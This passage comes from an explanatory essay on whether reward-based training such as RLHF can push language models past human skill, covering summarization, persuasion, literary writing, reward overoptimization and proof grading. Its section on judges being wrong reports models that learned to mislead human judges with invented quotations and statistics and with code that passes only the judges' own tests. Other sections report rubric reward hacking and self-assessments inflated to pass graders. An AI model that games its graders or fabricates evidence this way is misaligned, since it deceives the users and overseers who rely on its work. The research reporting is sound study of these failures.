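| T5, a Google model trained to imitate the news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
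| 6.7B model trained to imitate the news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B model trained on feedback about Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model trained to imitate Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

The gains from feedback carried over to a new kind of text, where the feedback model scored far above the model that had only imitated Reddit summaries. It came close to the human references but didn't match them. Its summaries were little more than half as long as the references, and its scores rose with length, so longer summaries might have closed the gap.

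The paper behind Lee's claim also contains a case of imitation outscoring the people imitated. T5, trained to imitate the human references, beat them at the same length. This is a modest achievement, since copying the first three sentences of an article scored higher than both T5 and the references. The references were bullet-point highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. In 20 cases where judges strongly preferred the copied sentences, the researchers found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article.

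Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's biggest gap. The judges spent thousands of hours comparing summaries and no time writing them. A fair comparison would have included a model that imitated summaries written by the same trained people with the same care, but the team decided this would cost too much. The experiment instead compares a reward based on careful judges with imitation of casual writers. Some of the difference between 61% and 43% may therefore come from the judges' higher standards, which a model could have learned from good examples.

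Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, came a little closer to that missing comparison. They wrote comments on 100 model-written summaries of Reddit posts from the same dataset. A large model used each comment to write 20 revisions of the summary, and the researchers kept the revision that best matched the comment. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the 100 revisions. Judges preferred its summaries to those written by the posters 51% of the time (± 5 points). The rate was 44% when GPT-3 was fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries and 19% without fine-tuning.

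So better examples let an imitator match the posters without a reward model. It didn't surpass them as OpenAI's models had, but the two experiments used different models and judges, and the imitator learned from only 100 examples, while OpenAI used 64,832 comparisons. Making the examples also took a good deal of judgment, since a person criticized each summary and a program chose among 20 attempts to fix it.

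### Why choosing among answers helps

A judge can improve a model's output without showing the model any better answers than its own. The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the judge picks the best.

Suppose that the model is exactly as good as a human writer, in the sense that its answers and the writer's come from the same distribution of quality, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Put the model's n answers in a pile with the writer's one. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best in the pile, and the model wins if the best is one of its own. The chance of that is

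n / (n + 1)

With n = 16 the model wins 16/17 of the time, or 94%. Against the best of m writers who each submit one answer, the pile holds n + m answers and the chance becomes

n / (n + m)

With n = 16 and m = 100, this is 16/116, or just under 14%. The model would need 100 attempts to have an even chance. Its selected answers are therefore far above human level if the baseline is one typical writer, but well below it if the baseline is the best of a hundred.

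The formula treats all writers as equally good on average. But a writer whose ordinary work is better than anything the model ever produces would win no matter how many answers the model wrote.

The model can start below the human average, though. If quality follows a bell curve and the model's average is one standard deviation below the writer's, a single answer from the model beats the writer's about 24% of the time, and the best of 16 beats it about 75% of the time. Lee's condition that a model must already be near human level still has some support, because a model that starts four standard deviations below would need a huge number of attempts to match the writer's answer once.

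Real judges make mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues' judges agreed with one another on 72% of the comparisons used for training. If quality and judging errors both follow bell curves, and different judges' errors are independent, that rate implies that the errors have a little over half the variance of true quality. With one such judge scoring the 16 answers, the model's chance of beating a single writer falls from 94% to about 87%, and its chance of beating the best of 100 falls from 14% to about 10%. Random error weakens selection but doesn't reverse it. Adding judges helps. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority view of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

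A shared bias is more harmful, because its effect grows as more answers are generated. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model favored long summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. A reward model with this bias will usually still choose sensibly between two summaries, but it has many more chances to pick a long and not very good one from a thousand. In the same paper, summaries got worse once they were optimized strongly enough against an early reward model.

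Reinforcement learning does something similar to best-of-n, but it changes the model's weights so that the model gives the better answer on its first attempt. When Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods at the same average reward, judges thought the summaries were about equally good.

With either method, the gain depends on how much the model's answers differ, because a judge can't improve the result much by choosing among 16 nearly identical answers.

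### Literary writing

Reddit posters are a weak comparison group by the standards of 2026, when the better experiments use people who are good at the task. In creative writing, the results have depended heavily on who judges. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tabulates six earlier studies in which average readers preferred AI writing, in one case to that of top human writers, while literary experts preferred professional writers' work.

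Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the same human and AI passages without knowing which were which.

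The reported odds imply that the MFA readers chose the AI passage as better written only about 27% of the time, while general readers chose it about 57% of the time. All three models had been through their developers' preference training, so in this test models trained to please people did well with general readers but not with experts. However, the general readers hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the MFA readers.

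The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 individual authors, which is pure imitation. The MFA readers now preferred the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for faithfulness to the author's style. General readers preferred it 70% and 80% of the time. An AI detector called Pangram recognized 97% of the AI passages before the fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Clichés had explained part of the MFA readers' dislike of machine-sounding passages, but that effect almost disappeared after the fine-tuning.

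*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal with 28 expert and 131 lay judges. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but preferred the AI writing in 62% after the models were fine-tuned on an author's books. Lay judges preferred the AI writing in both conditions. In later interviews, some of the writers said the experience had shaken their confidence in their own taste.

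For expert readers, imitation succeeded where preference training had failed, which is the opposite of what Lee's argument would suggest. But the fine-tuned model only beat MFA writers who were also imitating Han Kang and Rushdie. Nobody tested whether it could beat Han Kang and Rushdie themselves, and a model that imitates great writers well can surpass skilled writers without being better than the ones it learned from.

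These experiments also don't isolate the effect of the reward, because they measure what author-specific imitation adds to a model that has already had preference training. Measuring the effect of preference training would require fine-tuning a base model on the same books and comparing the two. The clichés may come from preference training, which would fit 张's remark that reinforcement learning leads models back to the same themes and names, but the experiments didn't test this. No developer had trained these models on a reward from MFA readers. A reward based on expert taste might do much better with experts than one based on the taste of paid contractors, so the prompted chatbots' poor results are better evidence about whose judgments the developers collected than about rewards in general.

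### Persuasion

Persuasion has an advantage over literature as a test, because researchers can measure whether the listener's opinion changed instead of asking whether the argument was good. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the early studies and found that models could match people, though results varied widely between studies.

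*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, is the most demanding comparison so far. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The models were commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international championship, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

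The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the models beat the debaters by another 4.6 points. The models beat ordinary crowdworkers by 8.2 points. None of the 318 individual persuaders had an estimated effect larger than the AI's. In a separate test, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

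Much of this lead comes from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. The researchers then held the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, and gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour practice sessions against the model that had beaten them. Under these conditions the estimated difference was 0.0 points, so the model was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. That is still a very high level, but it isn't evidence that the model can make better arguments than people can.

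It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond text chats with paid participants. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) writes that current models probably don't out-persuade professionals in the real world. Linch also distinguishes the median professional from the peak human level, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion in real campaigns, even though every campaign could buy it. Tadepalli thinks this matters beyond politics, because persuasion is one of the few hard-to-grade skills for which laboratory results can be compared with real-world evidence.

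The comparison with debaters can't show what the reward contributed, because it tested finished products whose developers had used imitation, rewards and much else. An earlier experiment separated the effect of the reward from that of imitation, though it had no human competitors. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested four versions each of two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The first version had no training for persuasion. The second was trained to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round of the study, in which models had talked to people. For the third, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and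 sent the one with the highest score. The fourth combined imitation with the reward model.

Choosing by reward, here best-of-n with a learned judge, made the models 2.3 points more persuasive. Imitating the best conversations added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Choosing by reward raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The experiment comes close to the fair test that the summarization experiment lacked, because imitation and reward both used records of which conversations had changed people's minds. However, the examples came from models, so the experiment doesn't show what imitating excellent human persuaders would achieve.

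The same method added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The researchers suspect that those models' replies vary less, which would give the reward model less to choose from and so reduce the gain from best-of-n selection. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate, and a reward for changing minds does not penalize false claims that persuade people.

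A newer experiment, by contrast, detected no clear gain from optimizing for persuasiveness. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and divided 835 Americans into five groups. Three groups read arguments on ten political questions, with each group's arguments written by the model after a different training stage. Of the other two groups, one read a neutral text and the other read arguments by GPT-4. The first stage was fine-tuning on conspiracy websites, to stop the model refusing requests to be persuasive. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments then increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations over the first stage alone. The final stage was preference optimization, which makes the more persuasive of two arguments more probable relative to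 the less persuasive one. It added 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, though with around 170 people in each group the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 0.2.

The two experiments' results may conflict because they used human judgments in different ways. Dalmiere and colleagues built their preference pairs from finished arguments by others, taken from the same collection the model had just imitated, so the model had little new to learn in the last stage. The reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues scored replies that the persuader had just written for one particular listener, so it could pick out a good reply that appeared in no dataset. If this is the reason, judging the model's own attempts helps much more than only recording people's preferences in the training data.

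## What happens when a model is optimized hard against human judgment

If a policy is optimized hard enough against a reward model, its answers get worse while its score keeps rising. For skills that no program can check, Lee's conjecture holds only if the policy surpasses human level before its answers start getting worse, and only if the judges were right about which answers were better.

### How score and quality come apart

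Stiennon and colleagues observed this turning point in the same project that produced summaries people preferred to the Reddit posters' own. They optimized a series of policies against an early reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how heavily each was optimized. Judges compared each policy's summaries with the posters'. Light optimization improved the summaries, but as optimization increased, the judges' approval fell further below what the reward model predicted. At the extreme, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

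The project's later reward models were good at ordinary comparisons. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the larger model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. The model also detected 97% of cases where someone had swapped people's roles in a summary. Its known weakness was its bias toward longer summaries, which strong optimization tends to exploit.

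A fixed formula did worse than the learned reward. ROUGE, a standard measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human reference. It matched the judges' choices in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitating model, but in only about 50% of those between summaries from the models trained on feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward models still matched the judges' choices in 62% of comparisons between those better summaries. Optimizing for ROUGE with best-of-n made quality peak sooner and at a much lower level than optimizing for any of the reward models.

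### The shape of the curve

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimized policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model, which could score as many answers as they wanted.

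Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score R, which starts at 0, followed one of two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how much real quality the policy initially gains per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

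Suppose that α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n. The slope of the curve is 0.5 − 0.2d, so the gold score peaks at 0.625 when d = 2.5. The KL divergence there is d², or 6.25. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 6.25 near n = 1,400. A developer who draws more samples than that gets worse answers on average. But 16 samples already give a score of 0.49, and the gain wouldn't vanish until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. With these numbers, drawing too many samples mainly wastes computing power.

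Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The constants differ between the two methods, so the example above doesn't apply here. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β but nearly the same α. If α is 0.5, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the best achievable score from 0.90 to 1.55. According to this formula, a moderately better reward model allows much more optimization.

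More comparison data also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

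Random error alone can't explain why quality falls. If a proxy's score were the true quality plus independent bell-curve noise, selecting for the score would raise quality by a fixed share of the apparent gain:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise in the proxy's scores had half the variance of true quality, two thirds of the apparent gain would be real, no matter how hard the model was optimized. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

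Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

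Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

Beyond a certain distance, the comparisons contain too little information to support more optimization. The researchers derived the formula from a simple model in which answer quality follows a bell curve. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

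The formula sets no limit at human level, but the gain grows slowly with more data. If the policy may move as far as the data support, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only about a quarter. A developer who starts near human level might therefore pass people with a modest amount of data and then need much more for each further step. "Rapidly" could be accurate for the first part of Lee's prediction but not for what follows.

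### When the judges are wrong

In all of these simulations, the gold model is right by definition, so the curves show how a reward model diverges from its judge but leave out any gap between what the judge prefers and what is actually good. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured that gap with real people, on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model of the same size wrote code for difficult problems. The researchers first trained each model to imitate good examples, then optimized it with PPO against a reward meant to resemble human judgment.

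For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about such questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check code with a couple of simple tests.

The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge whether the models' outputs were correct, without telling them which model had produced each one. The researchers paid these judges more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code.

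| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

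The outputs were hardly more correct than before, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the optimized model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so the judges hadn't become careless. The reading model learned to invent convincing quotations and statistics, and to defend wrong answers without contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests but failed the full set.

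*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) found serious problems in the code behind the reading experiment. The code cut each passage from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before giving it to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models weren't given the passage. So the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward could only measure how plausible its argument sounded.

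The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model that could read whole passages, and gave the reward model the whole passages too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the score no longer rose while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, only about a third of whose problems were affected by the cuts.

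The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It does show that a policy can learn to fool real people by optimizing a stand-in for their judgment, if that stand-in can't detect errors. When Wen and colleagues optimized models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled the judges far less often, which supports this reading.

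How well a human preference measures quality depends on how well the judge can check the work. The summarization judges could read a whole Reddit post and compare it with a summary of at most 48 tokens, so their preference is decent evidence of quality. Nobody can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes, and a preference formed in that time mostly reflects how plausible the work seems. As models take on longer work, more human judgments will have this problem unless developers give the judges more time or help.

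Newer comparisons, written checklists, assisted judges and training methods that tolerate bad labels have each helped in experiments. But none of the experiments below trained a policy on people's judgments and then showed with an independent test that the policy's work was better than those people could reliably judge.

### Fresh comparisons

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, the obvious remedy is to show those answers to the judges. Developers can stop after a while, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what k such rounds should achieve if α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up:

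R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k. In the reinforcement-learning example with β = 0.2 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add about 1.2 to a score of 0.9.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated judge. After one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. The score stayed positive when each round used new comparisons and restarted training from the supervised model. Keeping all the old comparisons worked best. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. When training continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, policies that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with an updated reward model.

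New comparisons make the reward model match the judge more closely, which is useful if the judge is good. But they can't correct a mistake that the judge also makes. A reader who believes an invented quotation in the first round will probably believe a more convincing one in the fourth, and the new data will then train the reward model to score such quotations highly.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits a judgment into smaller ones. For a medical question, it might list the diagnoses and warnings an answer should include, each with a weight. A language model grades the answer on every item, and the reward is the fraction of the total weight the answer earns. An expert can write the rubric once, and the grader can then apply it to thousands of attempts. The reward could therefore reflect a physician's judgment instead of a hurried contractor's.

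Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. They used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three frontier models from different companies checked the results. At each stage, the researchers measured how often all three checkers rejected the credit on rubric items for which the Qwen model had just started to earn it.

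With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the newly earned credit was for things the answers hadn't done. The grader often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, or gave credit for a claim the answer only implied. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

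A stronger grader didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole without it. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include but not every possible error, so the policy learned to write long, comprehensive answers with more false claims.

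Models, not physicians, made these judgments, and the models may miss the same errors. Still, the judgments show that even a capable grader using an expert's list can reward worse answers if the list is incomplete.

Several newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that rubric rewards, when tested on unfamiliar material, rise and then decay much like Gao and colleagues' curves. It proposes scoring a random subset of the rubric items at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the items during training in response to the policy's errors, and measures success with a panel of three stronger models. A panel of models can show that the policy exploits its grader less, but the policy would have to be compared with skilled people to show that it has surpassed them.

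### Judges with assistance

Judges could also use AI to check the work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having crowdworkers and an AI rater judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model, were accurate. Crowdworkers using the web were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The AI rater, which searched the web, sampled its verdict 50 times and took the most common one, was right 87.7% of the time.

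People still improved accuracy. The researchers used agreement among the 50 samples as a measure of the AI's confidence and had people judge the sentences where it was lowest. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found.

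When people saw the AI's verdict and confidence along with the search results, they relied on the AI too much and accepted its mistakes. As raters became more skilled, the search results stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made their judgments worse.

This is the clearest case in which a judging system has remained better than an unaided human judge. The gain over the AI alone was fairly small, though, and such gains are unusual. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, OpenAI's assistant for finding bugs, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

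The experiment also relied on careful human raters to decide which sentences were accurate, so it shows that assistance can lift crowdworkers toward those raters' level, but not whether it would take anyone past it. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the improved ratings. Such training would push the policy toward answers that exploit the errors the combined system still makes in 9% of cases. The system's accuracy on ordinary Gemini answers is little evidence of how accurately it would rate those answers.

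### Training strong models on weak labels

The other methods try to improve the judgments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model could learn to do a task correctly from judgments that stay bad. A strong model may already know much of what makes an answer correct, so labels with many errors might be enough to show it which task to do.

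The team at OpenAI used small language models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find out what it could do at best, and calculated the share of the gap it had closed:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

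If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would close none of it.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. The researchers then added a term to the training loss that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers when the labels disagreed, which raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

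The results were much worse on reward modeling, the task that matters most for RLHF. When a weak model labeled the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If the gap between the two models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once, because it had begun to learn the weak model's mistakes.

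Later work has improved the method without removing this limit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues from theory that the supervisor must generalize well and that the student shouldn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) introduces a method that learns to give more weight to the more reliable of several supervisors, which helps when new examples differ from the familiar ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a method that skips labels likely to do harm. It does better than methods that use every label, but the paper still describes existing approaches as far from recovering what strong models can do.

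Surpassing a weak supervisor is different from surpassing people. GPT-4 had read a great deal of competent human writing before a GPT-2-level model labeled anything for it, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made its abilities artificially easy to bring out. A model more capable than the best people at some skill would have no human examples of the performance its training was meant to bring out. It might also be better at predicting human mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting a small model's, which would make it easier to copy its judges' mistakes than to correct them.

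## Rewards a program can check: results beyond human level

Fluent writing can sway a hurried judge, but not a program that checks every step of a proof. A policy can therefore train for a long time on rewards from such a program without learning to write convincing nonsense. Developers have taken this approach furthest in mathematics, and by late 2026 language models had solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. It is harder to say how much reinforcement learning contributed to these results, because the companies with the most striking ones have disclosed little about how they trained their models.

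### From final answers to proofs

The simplest checkable reward compares the model's final answer with the known correct answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers, the model's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average entrant's score. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the full *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek therefore started with thousands of readable examples and alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. It added a reward model of human preferences only in the last stage, after the model had developed its reasoning skills.

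Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewards for correct final answers took models from poor scores to the top of contests like the AIME within a year. That left little room for further gains on such contests. But a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof has no final number to check. Models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. To reward proofs, a developer can have the model write them in a language that a computer can check, or build a grader that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

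### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs as code. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain how they turned this check into a reward.

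The AlphaProof system treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is what the system still has to prove, and a move is a Lean command, such as one that rewrites an equation or splits the problem into cases. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how far the proof is from complete. A search modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, then tries the promising moves. When Lean accepts a finished proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the moves that led to it.

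People have written far less mathematics in Lean than in English, so the team first needed problems to train on. It used a version of Gemini to turn about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslated problem is often still useful for training, because Lean correctly checks any proof of the statement as written.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training during the test. It generates many variants of each problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and runs reinforcement learning on them. The model can't learn from a problem it never solves, but some of the variants are easier, and solving them can teach it a technique required for the original problem.

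Google DeepMind (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. These included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

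With a reliable reward, 80 million training statements and days of computing, AlphaProof outperformed most of the world's best school mathematicians, but not the very best. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), the researchers also acknowledged that it has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its two graders

DeepSeek had also worked with Lean. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that a model trained on Lean proofs had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which are taken from the Putnam competition, North America's leading mathematics contest for undergraduates. Seven months later, the company returned to proofs in ordinary prose for DeepSeekMath-V2. No program can check those proofs, so Shao and colleagues trained a language model to grade them.

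The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. Reinforcement learning then trained the grader to match the mathematicians:

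reward = 1 − | grader's score − expert's score |

Under this rule, the grader earns the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The team therefore trained a second grader to read the first one's criticism and judge whether the flaws are real and justify the score. The second grader learned from a set of criticisms that mathematicians had rated. The team then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The average rating of the first grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader, whose ratings affected the reward, also measured this improvement.

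The prover has to write a proof and then assess it. Leaving aside a condition on format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-criticism)

Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment because, without it, the prover tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the grader could easily find mistakes. A perfect proof earns 1 if the self-assessment also rates it perfect. A proof with small errors earns 0.62 if the self-assessment reports them accurately and at most 0.50 if it reports none. A worthless proof earns 0.24 with an honest self-assessment and nothing if it is rated perfect.

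Both graders are learned reward models, so the prover could in principle exploit their errors, as policies have done with other reward models. DeepSeek tried to keep the grader ahead of the prover by retraining it in every round on new proofs that were hard to judge. Mathematicians labeled these proofs at first, and an automatic procedure labeled them in the last two rounds. In that procedure, the grader read each proof many times, the second grader checked every criticism, and the proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed criticisms supported. If no genuine flaw was found in any reading, the proof received a 1.

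Repeated reading can catch mistakes that a grader would usually miss in a single reading. If one reading has a 10% chance of catching a subtle mistake, and the readings are independent, then 64 readings have a 99.9% chance of catching it. But rereading won't help with a kind of mistake that the grader never notices. False alarms also need to be rare, because a grader that raised one in 5% of readings would pass a sound proof 64 times in a row only about 4% of the time.

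DeepSeek used the same rule when it tested the model on its hardest problems. The prover started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 assessments of each proof. In every round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight assessments and wrote 512 revisions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the best proof:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points | Human comparison |
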